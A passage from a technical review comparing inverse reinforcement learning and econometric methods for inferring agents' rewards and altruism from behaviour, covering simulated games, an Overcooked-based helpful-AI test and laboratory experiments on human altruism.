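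The third test varied the width of the Gaussian prior on intrinsic rewards. Both methods had trouble when the prior was very narrow or very wide, and with the widest priors the reward estimates were no better than random guesses. The prior applies to a parameter φ that can be any number, and an S-shaped function converts φ into a reward between 0 and 1. If φ has a standard deviation of 10, about 83% of the prior probability falls on rewards below 0.1 or above 0.9, so the observer starts out expecting extreme rewards almost everywhere, without knowing which ones are high. These wide priors are therefore not uniform over rewards, although Villin and Dimitrakakis describe them as nearly uniform.

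Villin and Dimitrakakis conclude that both methods are resilient to a wrong prior, although estimates of altruism are more sensitive to the settings than estimates of intrinsic rewards. The claim of resilience holds for beliefs about β but is hard to reconcile with the results for the reward prior.

### Why did DRP lose with four groups?

DRP assumes that agents play a QRE, and every agent in these games did. Dropping a true assumption cannot in itself make an estimate more accurate, so this assumption alone does not explain why DRP did worse than PORP. Villin and Dimitrakakis's statement that PORP "performs significantly better than approaches making behavioural assumptions" wrongly suggests that it does.

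If the observer also has the true prior, the mean of the exact posterior has the smallest expected squared error of any estimate, so PORP could not beat it on average. DRP as Villin and Dimitrakakis ran it must therefore differ from this exact calculation in some way other than its model of equilibrium behaviour.

One is the treatment of β. As explained earlier, neither DRP's formula nor its algorithm uses the correct likelihood when all the agents have the same fixed β, as they did here.

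The reward priors are also wrong, and differ between the methods. The true rewards are all 0 or 1. The prior on φ has a standard deviation of 1/40 for DRP and 1/6 for PORP, so before seeing any data the observer expects almost every reward to be close to 0.5, give or take 0.006 under DRP and 0.04 under PORP. A reward of 0.9 is 88 standard deviations from the centre of DRP's prior and 13 from the centre of PORP's. The width of this prior strongly affects both methods, so testing each at only one width cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the prior. A fairer test would run both methods at a range of widths on the same games.

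Different priors can't be the whole explanation, though. In the earlier version's small games, both methods used uniform priors on the rewards. The agents had the same intrinsic rewards, with a single rewarded action in a single state, and their altruism weights lay between −1 and 1. Still, only PORP with the stability gap and the Langevin walk consistently separated altruism from intrinsic rewards.

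Those games do provide evidence of sampling error. PORP did better with the Langevin walk than with Metropolis–Hastings, although both were supposed to sample from the same posterior and would have agreed if both had run for long enough. Villin and Dimitrakakis listed this as a limitation, writing that it "remains unclear why some sampling methods underperform". Those games had only 15 rewards and three altruism weights to infer, while the main test has 10,244 unknowns, which is much harder. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that Markov chain Monte Carlo, the family these samplers belong to, can sample from the true posterior over rewards but works poorly in many dimensions.

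The scoring could also matter. In the earlier version, Villin and Dimitrakakis averaged the errors over samples from the posterior. A random draw from an exact posterior has twice the expected squared error of the posterior's mean, because the spread of the draws adds to the error of the mean. A method whose posterior was too narrow would therefore score better than an exact one with an equally accurate mean. If the later version scores the methods the same way, this could produce up to a twofold difference, and DRP's altruism error was 1.7 times PORP's.

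The single-group result fits this reading, since DRP used the same equilibrium model there and was by far the most accurate method. Neither result tests PORP's supposed advantage, its tolerance of agents who do not play a QRE.

### Three chefs in a kitchen

Villin and Dimitrakakis also built a larger and more structured game, based on the video game *Overcooked*. Three chefs take turns working in pairs to make tomato soup in a small kitchen. The game has 3,420 states and five actions. The chefs can help each other by passing ingredients across a table, or get in the way by blocking the pot. The first chef gets a reward for delivering soup, the second for both cooking and delivering, and the third for cooking. All three are selfish or slightly spiteful, with altruism weights between −0.25 and 0.

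The observer saw 1,000 trajectories, either all from the first two chefs or split evenly among the three possible pairs. DRP and the imitation gap needed too much computation to include, so this experiment cannot show which method is more accurate. It shows only that PORP with the stability gap can handle a game that was impractical for DRP.

The purpose was to find out whether the inferred rewards could be used to design a helpful partner. An AI took the place of one of the first two chefs and acted to maximise

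r̂_own + λ_AI × r̂_partner

where r̂_own is the inferred intrinsic reward of the chef it replaced, r̂_partner is that of the remaining chef, and Villin and Dimitrakakis chose λ_AI. They varied λ_AI from −8 to 8. The remaining chef acted selfishly on its true rewards. They then compared how well that chef did with how well it would have done beside an AI that knew the true rewards. For reference they added behaviour cloning, which simply copies the policies seen in the data. They ran the experiment with five random seeds.

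| Method | Pairs seen | Altruism error | Reward error | Error in copying the ideal AI's policy | Error in the chef's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PORP, stability gap | 3 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.082 | 0.025 |
| PORP, stability gap | 1 | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.340 | 0.330 |
| MAMQL | 1 | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.254 | 0.450 |
| Behaviour cloning | not stated | – | – | 0.188 | 0.548 |

With three pairs, PORP's AI closely matched the ideal one across the whole range of λ_AI, even though the observer had never seen an altruistic chef. With one pair, PORP's welfare error was 13 times as large as with three. Again, much of the difference between PORP and MAMQL comes from the additional pairs. With one pair each, the two had similar altruism errors, and MAMQL's AI was closer to the ideal policy than PORP's.

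PORP estimated altruism less accurately than its low error of 0.008 suggests. If random guessing again means a uniform draw from −5 to 5, this score corresponds to a typical miss of at least 0.26 in λ, which is more than the whole range of the chefs' true weights. Assuming that every chef was perfectly selfish would have been off by only 0.14. PORP correctly placed the chefs near zero but probably could not tell which of them was more spiteful. This did no harm in this test, because the AI ignores the inferred altruism weights and uses the inferred intrinsic rewards with a λ_AI that its designers choose.

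The earlier version of the paper used a simpler kitchen with 390 states, in which all the agents had the same intrinsic rewards and their altruism weights were 0, 0.5 and 1. Villin and Dimitrakakis ran only PORP in this kitchen, with 3,072 trajectories. Its altruism error, this time measured as an average absolute error, was 1.16 times that of random guessing when the observer saw only one pair and 0.46 times when it saw all three. The reward error fell from 0.62 to 0.21. Even thousands of trajectories from one pair were therefore not enough to identify altruism, and the estimates from three pairs were still far from exact.

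### How a helpful AI can do harm

The designers raised λ_AI to get more kindness, but with MAMQL's estimates this did not make the remaining chef better off, and in some cases made it worse off.

The ambiguity described in the section on identification can produce exactly this pattern. Suppose that two chefs are both selfish and that their rewards, r_1 and r_2, depend only on the state of the kitchen. An observer who has seen only this pair could explain their behaviour perfectly by supposing that both have λ = 3 and that their intrinsic rewards are

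r̂_1 = (3r_2 − r_1)/8 and r̂_2 = (3r_1 − r_2)/8

Adding r̂_1 to three times r̂_2 gives back r_1, so the first chef behaves as before, and the same is true of the second. Requiring rewards to lie between 0 and 1 does not rule this explanation out, because adding 1/8 to both inferred rewards puts them in that range without changing any behaviour.

Now let an AI replace the first chef and maximise r̂_1 + λ_AI × r̂_2. The weight it puts on the second chef's *true* reward is

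(3 − λ_AI)/8

At λ_AI = 0, the AI is meant to be selfish but gives the chef's welfare a weight of 0.375. At λ_AI = 3, the weight is zero. At λ_AI = 8, the AI is meant to be most generous, but the weight is −0.625, so it gains from making the chef worse off.

Nothing in the original data would reveal the mistake, but watching each chef with a different partner could.

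## Simulations from econometrics and machine learning

On problems that do not involve altruism, economists and machine learning researchers have also compared solving for behaviour under every candidate reward with plugging in observed behaviour. With one agent, plugging in was 2 to 100 times faster, but in some environments it needed about twice as much data. In games, the results depended on how the observer updated the plugged-in policies. One pseudo-likelihood method matched maximum likelihood almost exactly, while another converged to the wrong answer in most datasets.

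### One agent: running time

Sharma and colleagues compared their 2017 method, which plugs in conditional choice probabilities, with maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which solves the decision problem again after every change to the reward. In their simplest test, an agent crosses a grid to reach a target, while wind pushes it to a random neighbouring cell 30% of the time. Each method made 50 updates to the reward. On a 32-by-32 grid, their method took 271 seconds and maximum entropy took 584, about twice as long. On a 128-by-128 grid, which has 16 times as many states, their method took 3,119 seconds and maximum entropy took 15,062, about five times as long.

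The advantage also grew with the agent's patience. As the discount factor γ rose, the solving method's running time rose almost exponentially, while the plug-in method's hardly changed. A solver needs 44 rounds of updates to reduce its error to 1% at γ = 0.9, and about 460 at γ = 0.99. The plug-in method computes the observed policy's value by inverting one matrix, which takes the same work at any γ.

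Sanghvi and colleagues found larger differences in running time in 2021. They compared maximum causal entropy, which solves the decision problem again for every candidate reward function, with the nested pseudo-likelihood loop and the simple plug-in method. Their tasks included MountainCar, where a car has to build up enough speed to climb a hill, and Objectworld, where a neural network has to learn a reward that depends on the distances to coloured objects scattered over a grid.

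| Environment | States | Solving, seconds | Nested loop, seconds | Simple plug-in, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectworld | 256 | 32 | 4 | 2 |
| Objectworld | 1,024 | 472 | 30 | 11 |
| Objectworld | 4,096 | 10,699 | 341 | 104 |
| MountainCar | 10,000 | 4,196 | 589 | 194 |

The times themselves are now mainly of historical interest, but how they grow with the number of states is still informative. In Objectworld, a 16-fold increase in states increased the time about 330-fold for solving, 80-fold for the nested loop and 43-fold for the simple plug-in.

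The 2017 speed-ups were probably smaller because, at every update, Sharma and colleagues' algorithm still recalculates how often the agent would visit each state. In Sanghvi and colleagues' largest Objectworld, one update by the solving method took 5.1 seconds, including 2.9 to solve the decision problem and 2.1 to count visits. Removing only the first step would make an update about 2.3 times faster. Sanghvi and colleagues' plug-in method removes both steps, which made an update 37 times faster.

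The time saved also depends on the number of updates. In MountainCar, a plug-in update was 62 times faster than a solving update, but the whole calculation was only 22 times faster. The solving method's total time was enough for only about 37 updates. The plug-in method first spent 38 seconds on the visit counts, then seems to have made more than twice as many updates. Plugging in saves the most time when the search for the reward takes many updates.

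### One agent: how much data the first stage needs

Sanghvi and colleagues predicted that solving would do better with little data if a few features described the reward. They tested this in Obstacleworld, a grid in which a cell's reward depends only on whether it is a path (0.2), an obstacle (0) or the goal (1). They gave each method between 1 and 50 trajectories. With few trajectories, maximum causal entropy did well, while the simple plug-in and the nested loop were bad at both predicting the agent's behaviour and recovering the reward. With more trajectories, all three did about equally well.

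Maximum causal entropy uses the data only to estimate how much time the agent spends on paths, obstacles and the goal. A few trajectories are enough for this. The solver then computes what the agent would do in cells where the observer has never seen it. A plug-in method cannot predict this, so it needs a default policy for those cells.

Suppose an unseen cell has four exits, one of which leads to a prize worth 10 and the rest to nothing. The agent would take the exit to the prize 95% of the time, so the cell is worth 9.5 to it. An observer who assumes the agent chooses randomly in that cell values it at only 2.5 (leaving aside the bonus for randomness). To explain why the agent heads for the cell, the observer would have to estimate the prize at almost four times its true value.

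It also matters which states are missing. When Sanghvi and colleagues removed the policy estimates for a diagonal corridor across Obstacleworld, the nested loop still recovered the reward, but it failed when they instead removed the estimates for the whole region below the corridor. The agent's known behaviour on either side of the corridor still led towards the goal, whereas nothing in the missing region below it did. Maximum causal entropy did well in both cases.

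Solving loses its advantage when the features don't help in this way. In MountainCar, Sanghvi and colleagues gave every state its own reward parameter, so observing one state revealed nothing about the reward in another. All the methods did badly with few trajectories and about equally well with around 400 or more. Sanghvi and colleagues also estimated the car's dynamics from recorded trajectories, so scarce data could have hurt every method in the same way.

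Sharma and colleagues' results fall between these extremes. One of their tests used a 16-by-16 grid divided into blocks of cells that share a reward. Both methods did badly with fewer than 20 trajectories and well with more than 60, but in between, solving was clearly better. In Objectworld, solving needed about 20 trajectories to match the expert, and plugging in needed about 40. Sanghvi and colleagues saw no such difference in a larger Objectworld, so plugging in does not always need twice as much data.

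Villin and Dimitrakakis tested DRP and PORP on random games in which each agent has a separate intrinsic reward for every state and action, so those games resemble MountainCar more than Obstacleworld. A quantal response method might compare more favorably with a plug-in method in a game where a few features determine everyone's rewards.

### A direct test against maximum likelihood

Dearing and Blevins (*Review of Economic Studies*, 2025) compared their efficient pseudo-likelihood with the nested loop in three games. In one game, they also computed the full maximum likelihood estimate by solving for the equilibrium for each candidate set of parameters, as a quantal response method does.

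The simulation uses the game that Pesendorfer and Schmidt‐Dengler used in 2010 to show that the nested loop can fail. Each of two players acts with probability 1 + θ × (the other's probability of acting). The true θ is −2, so in the symmetric equilibrium both act a third of the time. Each pass of the loop roughly doubles any gap between the two players' estimated probabilities. The simulation drew 500 datasets of 5,000 observations each.

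| Method | Average estimate of θ (true value −2) | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | −2.002 | 0.0017 |
| Efficient pseudo-likelihood | −2.001 | 0.0017 |
| Nested loop | −1.034 | 0.9651 |

Efficient pseudo-likelihood converged in two passes every time. The nested loop came close to the truth in only 17 of the 500 datasets, and in the rest its estimates averaged −1.00. In this game, avoiding the equilibrium calculation did not reduce accuracy when the update accounted for the players' effects on each other. But the game has only one unknown parameter and no states, and the observer had far more data than necessary.

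### Two firms and three equilibria

In their second game, two firms decide in each period whether to operate in a market. A firm earns 1.2 if it operates alone, earns 2.4 less if its rival operates too, and pays 0.2 to enter. The game has four states, which record which firms operated in the previous period. The firms' private shocks follow a normal distribution, so their choice probabilities are close to softmax but not identical to it.

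The game has at least three equilibria. Dearing and Blevins generated 1,000 datasets from each of three equilibria, with either 250 or 1,000 observations. Only one of these three is stable under the nested loop's updates. The table gives the typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) in the estimated effect of competition, whose true value is −2.4. This parameter is the closest counterpart to altruism here, because estimating it depends on knowing what the other player does.

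| Method | Stable, 250 observations | Stable, 1,000 | Unstable, 250 | Unstable, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple plug-in | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Nested loop, run until it stops | 0.24 | 0.10 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Efficient method, one pass | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| Efficient method, run until it stops | 0.23 | 0.09 | 0.64 | 0.29 |

At the unstable equilibrium, quadrupling the data more than halved the efficient method's error but hardly changed the nested loop's. With 1,000 observations, the loop's average estimate was about −1.74, so an observer would think the firms cared much less about each other's presence than they did. The loop converged in 99.7% of those datasets, so a failure to converge would rarely have alerted the observer to the error.

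With only 250 observations, the nested loop's error at the unstable equilibrium was barely larger than the efficient method's. With so little data, random error is about as large as the error from converging on the wrong answer.

The table also shows that the large-sample theory may guarantee little at these sample sizes. In large samples, one pass of the efficient method should match maximum likelihood, but at the stable equilibrium it had twice the error of the converged estimate even with 1,000 observations. At the unstable equilibrium with 250 observations, one pass was slightly worse than the simple plug-in.

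The efficient method was faster here because it needed fewer passes. At the stable equilibrium with 1,000 observations, it typically took 6 passes and the nested loop took 70. On an 18-core computer, the efficient method processed all 1,000 datasets in 4 seconds and the nested loop took 35.

The efficient method is more sensitive than the nested loop to a poor first stage. Dearing and Blevins averaged the observed frequencies with random numbers, giving each equal weight, and started both methods from the result. At the stable equilibrium with 250 observations, the efficient method's error rose from 0.23 to 0.47, and the nested loop's from 0.24 to 0.36. This fits the theory that Newton-like methods are reliable only when they start close to the answer.

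Trying several starting points helps the efficient method but not the loop. Dearing and Blevins started each method from five completely random sets of policies and kept the result with the highest likelihood. At the unstable equilibrium with 1,000 observations, the average estimate of the competition effect was −2.37 for the efficient method and −1.75 for the loop.

### Five firms

The third game has 160 states and five firms with different fixed costs. Dearing and Blevins varied how much each firm loses from competition and again generated 1,000 datasets for each setting. The errors below are for estimates of the strength of competition from 6,400 observations, and the times are averages per dataset.

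| Method | Weak competition (1) | Medium (2.5) | Strong (4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple plug-in | 0.16 in 0.04 s | 0.33 in 0.04 s | 0.41 in 0.04 s |
| Nested loop, up to 100 passes | 0.18 in 0.15 s | 0.22 in 2.19 s | 1.38 in 3.33 s |
| Efficient method, run until it stops | 0.17 in 0.55 s | 0.30 in 0.59 s | 0.15 in 0.62 s |

When competition was weak, the simple plug-in was as accurate as the other methods and took a fraction of the time. The firms' behaviour depended so little on their rivals that modelling this dependence more carefully did not improve accuracy. When competition was strong, the efficient method's error was less than half the simple plug-in's.

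The nested loop's low error under medium-strength competition is misleading. As Dearing and Blevins explain, the loop becomes unstable when the estimated strength of competition passes about 2.4, so its estimates cluster just below that value, which is by chance near the true one. It failed to converge in 69% of the datasets. With strong competition it never converged, and its estimates still clustered around 2.6, although the true value was 4. Stopping after three passes gave an error of 0.58, a larger error than not repeating the calculation at all.

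A pass of the efficient method took three to eight times as long as one of the nested loop, far less than the worst-case factor of 200 for a game of this size. Other efficient estimators can be much slower. Dearing and Blevins cite simulations by Bugni and Bunting in which a minimum-distance method took 12 to 26 times as long per pass as the nested loop, even with only two players and four states.

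### Larger games with neural networks

When a game has too many states to list, machine learning methods train neural networks to represent rewards and policies, because an observer cannot tabulate frequencies or invert a matrix of visits.

"Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning" (2019) tested MA-AIRL, the adversarial pseudo-likelihood method, on three games in which agents move around a simulated plane. In the first, three agents must cover three landmarks. In the second, a speaker guides a listener to a landmark. In the third, one agent tries to reach a target landmark while an opponent tries to guess which landmark is the target and block the way. The observer saw 200 episodes of 50 steps. The correlation between inferred and true rewards was 0.88 in the first game, 0.85 in the second and 0.69 in the third, compared with 0.56, 0.61 and 0.44 for an earlier adversarial method,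 MA-GAIL.

A correlation of 0.69 leaves about half of the variation in rewards unexplained. Correlation also ignores the scale of the rewards, which matters when an observer compares one agent's gains with another's. In the cooperative games, the inferred rewards of different agents were highly correlated, although the method had no information that the agents were cooperating. That is encouraging, but MA-AIRL infers combined rewards, so it cannot distinguish altruists from selfish agents who all want the same thing.

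Gruver, Song and colleagues later wrote in *Multi-agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Latent Variables* that existing techniques, including MA-AIRL, used data inefficiently, trained unstably or scaled poorly to many agents. Their method uses similarities between the agents' behaviour to learn a shared reward function.

*Multi-Agent Inverse Q-Learning from Demonstrations* (Haynam, Khoja and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAMQL, the other baseline in Villin and Dimitrakakis's tests. MAMQL adjusts the values, policies and rewards together while the simulated agents train, rather than solving for a new equilibrium under every candidate reward or plugging in observed frequencies.

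The simulations used three games. In Gems, two agents collect gems of their own colour for 1 point each, or stand on purple gems at the same time for 6 points each. In a version of *Overcooked*, two cooks make soup. In the third game, four cars cross an intersection, each gaining 2 points for arriving and losing 4 for a collision.

| Game | Recorded steps | Expert's score | MAMQL's score | MA-AIRL's score | Practice episodes, MAMQL | Practice episodes, MA-AIRL |
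|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gems | 20,000 | 14.4 | 13.1 | 2.0 | 13,000 | 100,000 |
| *Overcooked* | 2,000 | 24.3 | 13.2 | 0.01 | 4,000 | 100,000 |
| Intersection | 70,000 | 1.72 | 1.71 | −1.62 | 10,000 | 100,000 |

Haynam and colleagues sometimes call the recorded steps "episodes", but they describe the datasets in steps. MA-AIRL's figure is exactly 100,000 in every game, which suggests that training stopped at a limit. MAMQL also kept its lead when the observer had less recorded behaviour.

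MAMQL uses recorded behaviour efficiently but also needs a great deal of simulated play. In Gems, 13,000 simulated episodes of 45 moves total 585,000 steps, about 29 times the length of the recording. Haynam and colleagues report the number of episodes until convergence instead of running times, so their results do not show how MAMQL compares in speed with methods that need no simulated play.

MAMQL's squared error in the rewards was 3 to 300 times smaller than the baselines'. The larger ratios may exaggerate the difference, since squared error heavily penalises rewards that are on the wrong scale or include harmless shaping, even if they explain behaviour perfectly.

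The number of players remains a problem for MAMQL. If each car has three actions, computing the exact value of one car's action means averaging over 27 combinations of the others' actions with four cars and 19,683 with ten. Haynam and colleagues avoid computing this average by using only the observed next state, which they acknowledge gives a biased estimate.

High scores do not guarantee that a method can identify altruism, as MAMQL's large altruism errors in Villin and Dimitrakakis's tests show.

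### Whose model generated the data?

Dearing and Blevins generated every dataset from an equilibrium, with the error distribution that the estimators assumed. This favours methods that use the equilibrium conditions to correct the observed frequencies. A simple plug-in does not need the other players to be in equilibrium, but data generated this way cannot show that advantage. None of the simulations includes a player who acts out of habit, like the partner in the earlier example.

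Other features of their design favour plugging in. Every dataset came from a single equilibrium, so the observer never pooled groups that behaved differently. They drew the observed states from the equilibrium's long-run distribution, so the data had the most observations of the states that mattered most often. The two-firm game has only four states, which makes the first stage easy.

Sanghvi and colleagues generated their Obstacleworld and MountainCar data from the softmax policy that all their methods assume. In Objectworld they instead used the best policy with random moves mixed in 30% of the time. The methods still performed about as well as one another, but this is weak evidence of robustness because they all incorrectly assume softmax there.

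The neural network studies are less tied to one model of behaviour. Their experts were programs that had learned to play by trial and error, and they had not necessarily reached a QRE or the turn-taking equilibrium that MA-AIRL assumes. But these programs were trained to earn as much reward as possible, so their mistakes may be quite unlike a person's. Haynam and colleagues warn that softmax choice may not capture the biases in human decisions.

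## Choices made by people

People, rather than a softmax model, made the choices and mistakes in this section. The data therefore show how well each family of methods performs when its model of behaviour is only roughly right.

In a laboratory game, the experimenter sets the money payoffs, so a researcher can hide one of them, estimate it from the players' choices and check the estimate against the true value. Estimates of altruism can't be checked this way, because nobody can look up how much a participant cares about a stranger.

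Money payoffs are also an imperfect check on estimated rewards if players care about one another. If player 1's action gives player 2 an extra 10 in a single outcome, and player 1's altruism weight λ is 0.1, an observer who assumes selfishness will overestimate player 1's own payoff in that outcome by 1. The estimate would still correctly describe the reward that guided player 1's choice.

### Recovering a hidden payoff

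Noti (2021), in *From Behavioral Theories to Econometrics*, compared six ways of estimating a hidden payoff. The data came from Selten and Chmura's (2008) experiment on 12 two-player games with two actions per player. In each of 108 sessions, eight people, four in each role, played one of the games for 200 rounds. For each session, Noti hid the game's eight payoffs one at a time and estimated each from the other seven and the session's average choice frequencies.

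For example, suppose action Up pays a player x if the opponent goes Left and nothing if the opponent goes Right, while Down always pays 5. The opponent goes Left half the time, and the player chooses Up 60% of the time. In a Nash equilibrium, a player who mixes two actions must be indifferent between them, so x/2 = 5 and x is 10. This estimate doesn't use the player's own 60%. Softmax choice does use it. With the rationality parameter β at 1.05, the value Noti used, Up's expected payoff must exceed Down's by ln(0.6/0.4)/1.05, or 0.39, so x is about 10.8.

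The softmax version is a plug-in estimate in this report's terms, because it takes the opponent's observed frequency as given, although Noti calls it a QRE estimate. A solving method would also have used the opponent's behaviour as evidence about x, because in a QRE the opponent responds to how often the player chooses Up.

Three more methods replace softmax with other accounts of imperfect choice:

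- **Action-sampling equilibrium:** each player recalls 12 of the opponent's past moves and picks the best reply to them.
- **Payoff-sampling equilibrium:** each player recalls six payoffs from each of their own actions and picks the action with the higher total.
- **Impulse-balance equilibrium:** after each round, a player feels drawn towards the other action if it would have paid more, with losses counting double. In equilibrium the pulls in the two directions balance.

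The sixth method, quantal regret, comes from earlier work by Nisan and Noti (2017). A player's regret is the difference between what the best single action would have earned, if played in every round against the opponent's actual moves, and what the player really earned. The observer computes the regret under every candidate x and averages the candidates with weights

exp(−c × regret)

where c is 3 and the candidates run from 0 to 22. In the example, this gives about 10.6. The weights have the same form as PORP's, with regret in place of the gap. Like the 2011 shortfall behind PORP, regret assumes neither softmax nor an equilibrium.

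| Method | Root mean squared error | Average error | Estimates within 3 of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantal regret | 2.32 | 2.09 | 81% |
| Action sampling | 2.39 | 2.04 | 85% |
| Payoff sampling | 2.59 | 2.18 | 85% |
| Impulse balance | 2.81 | 2.44 | 82% |
| QRE, plug-in | 2.82 | 2.25 | 83% |
| Nash | 3.41 | 2.99 | 69% |

All four behavioural equilibria clearly beat Nash. Quantal regret had the lowest root mean squared error, but its lead was statistically significant only over impulse balance and Nash. The behavioural methods more often came close to the true payoff but also made more large errors.

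The formulas suggest why. Suppose the opponent in the example goes Left only 10% of the time and Down pays 1. If the player's rate of choosing Up rises from 60% to 75%, the plug-in QRE estimate rises from 13.9 to 20.5, because the method divides by the 10%. The quantal regret estimate rises only from 11.2 to 12.3. When the data contain little information about a payoff, quantal regret returns a value near the middle of the permitted range, which is rarely exact but also rarely far off.

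The behavioural equilibria used a β of 1.05 and sample sizes of 6 and 12, the values that best fitted these same games when the payoffs were known. A real observer would not have that advantage. Quantal regret's c came from a rule of thumb, and learning it from the other 11 games did not change the results. Plug-in QRE made larger errors than quantal regret even with a well-chosen β.

### Games that people see only once

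After 200 rounds, players know roughly how their opponents behave. Chui, Hartline and Wright (2023), in *Non-Strategic Econometrics (for Initial Play)*, studied people without that experience. In their main treatment, 185 people recruited online each played 24 games once, against the previous participant's choices. Every game had three actions per player and random payoffs between 0 and 100 points.

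Chui and colleagues created the hidden quantity afterwards. They split every payoff into a number of units of a good, each worth v, and a payment:

payoff = payment + v × units

If v is 20, a payoff of 60 could be split into two units worth 20 each and a payment of 20. The observer knows the units and payments but not v. The participants had seen only the 60, so arithmetic mistakes could not affect the test. Chui and colleagues used five values of v and 25 random splits for each, which gave 125 tests from one set of choices.

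This closely resembles estimating λ when the payoffs are known, because the observer infers the weight on one known quantity relative to another while β is also unknown. The payments let the observer separate v from β. When Chui and colleagues set them to zero, so that only β × v affected behaviour, the model that had been most accurate estimated v at about 54 when its true value was 5.

Chui and colleagues compared Nash and QRE with the quantal cognitive hierarchy, a model of limited reasoning. In this model, people at level 0 do not think about the other player, and people at higher levels respond noisily to a mixture of the levels below. They tried two descriptions of level 0. In the simpler one, people choose at random. In the richer one, people sometimes choose at random and otherwise follow a mixture of simple rules, which favour the action with the highest possible payoff, the best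 worst case, the largest possible joint payoff or the smallest possible inequality.

| Model | Error when v = 5 | Error when v = 20 | Error when v = 80 | Tests within 10% of the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 1,041% | 64% | 20% | 12% |
| QRE | 14% | 11% | 10% | 50% |
| QRE, with some random players | 827% | 37% | 10% | 33% |
| QRE, with some rule-followers | 8% | 6% | 7% | 70% |
| Hierarchy, with random players | 193% | 12% | 8% | 52% |
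| Hierarchy, with rule-followers | 6% | 5% | 5% | 84% |
| Rule-followers only | 13% | 12% | 12% | 45% |

Plain QRE estimated v far better than Nash but was off by more than 10% in half the tests. Adding people who follow simple rules to the model roughly halved its error. Adding people who choose at random made its estimates much worse at low values of v, so the improvement from the rules did not come from allowing for more noise. The rules help because they depend on payoffs, so even non-strategic choices are informative about v.

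More accurate values also led to better predictions. Chui and colleagues fitted each model to half the games and predicted the average payoff in the other half. At v = 5, QRE's prediction was off by 24%, or 12% with rule-followers included.

Someone who cares about the other player might also follow two of the rules, the largest joint total and the smallest inequality. Participants could see both players' points, so some of the improvement may come from capturing concern for others, which the other models leave out, rather than a lack of strategic thinking. The experiment does not separate these two explanations.

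All the QRE results in the table are plug-in estimates. As a check, Chui and colleagues also fitted the model that includes rule-followers by solving for the equilibrium, which provides a rare direct comparison of the two families of methods on human choices.

| True v | Estimate from solving | Estimate from plugging in |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.86 | 4.92 |
| 10 | 9.80 | 10.16 |
| 20 | 19.86 | 19.63 |
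| 40 | 39.17 | 39.01 |
| 80 | 79.19 | 78.33 |

The two methods give nearly the same estimates of v, but quite different estimates of β and of the share of non-strategic people. Solving for the equilibrium put β between 0.27 and 0.49 and the share between 80% and 88%. Plugging in put β between 0.02 and 0.24 and the share between 45% and 55%. An observer who wants only v can skip solving for the equilibrium, but estimates of how careful or how strategic people are depend on the method.

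The conditions suited plugging in. With 185 people playing each game, the observed frequencies were precise, and there were no later states to value.

### Separating kindness from error

Public goods games provided some of the first estimates of altruism that allow for mistakes. Anderson, Goeree and Holt (1998), in *A theoretical analysis of altruism and decision error in public goods games*, worked out what a logit QRE predicts when players have both an altruism weight and a tendency to err. In the linear version of the game, every token that a player contributes costs the same and brings the same benefit. The probability of a contribution x is then proportional to

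exp(−β × x × net cost per token)

where the net cost is the value of keeping a token, minus the contributor's own return from giving it, minus λ times what it brings the others. With no noise, a player whose net cost is positive gives nothing. With pure noise, the average player gives half. Anything in between can come from altruism, error or both.

In this game, the others' contributions add the same amount to a player's payoff whatever that player does, so they don't affect the player's choice and nobody has to solve for an equilibrium. Quantal response and plug-in methods therefore give identical estimates. The results show whether an observer can tell altruism from error in real people, but not which family of methods is better.

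To tell the two apart, Goeree and colleagues set the giver's return and the others' return separately, as the first section described. Suppose each player has ten tokens worth 1 each if kept. A contributed token returns 0.6 to the giver and 0.6 to one other player. Consider three people:

- a careful altruist, with β = 1 and λ = 0.5
- a careless egoist, with β = 0.25 and λ = 0
- someone with β = 1 who doesn't care about the result but enjoys the act of giving, at 0.3 per token.

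| Return to the giver | Return to the other player | Altruist gives | Careless egoist gives | Person who enjoys giving gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 6.6 | 4.6 | 5.8 |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 6.6 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

All three give more when both returns rise together, but only the altruist responds to a higher return for the other player alone.

Goeree and colleagues had people make choices in ten such treatments. Participants played each game once and got no feedback between games, so their choices could not reflect learning or retaliation. Contributions generally rose with the return to others, which altruism predicts but carelessness and enjoyment of giving do not.

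Contributions also generally rose with group size. A fixed λ, as Villin and Dimitrakakis define it, predicts no such effect because it weights the *average* welfare of the other members. A token that brings 0.6 to each other member raises that average by 0.6 in a group of any size. A weight on their total welfare fits the result better. An observer who used the average would conclude that people become more altruistic in larger groups.

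The evidence on motives is mixed. Goeree and colleagues found mostly altruism, but Palfrey and Prisbrey (1997), using a similar design, found that the enjoyment of giving mattered more. Ashley, Ball and Eckel reanalysed two classic public goods experiments to see how individuals responded to what others gave. They found evidence that people dislike inequality, but little evidence of altruism, enjoyment of giving or the matching of others' contributions.

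### Motives that pass for altruism

These disagreements matter because a method that fits a single λ will return a number whatever the motive is. Take the first section's choice between A (10 for the agent, nothing for the other person) and B (6 and 8), where picking B 40% of the time at β = 1 implies a λ of 0.45. At least three other motives would produce the same 40%:

- guilt, which costs the agent 0.36 for every unit by which it ends up ahead
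- pleasure in giving, which adds 3.6 to the value of B however much the other person gains
- reciprocity, which gives the agent a λ of 0.45 towards someone who has been kind to it and 0 towards anyone else.

The table shows how often each agent would pick B if the situation changed. In the original choice, the other person has been kind to the agent.

| Motive | Original choice | B gives the other person only 4 | The other person already has 20 more | The other person is a stranger |
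|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | 40% | 10% | 40% | 40% |
| Guilt | 40% | 25% | 2% | 40% |
| Pleasure in giving | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Reciprocity | 40% | 10% | 40% | 2% |

An observer who has seen only the original choice and fits a single λ will predict the top row for all four agents.

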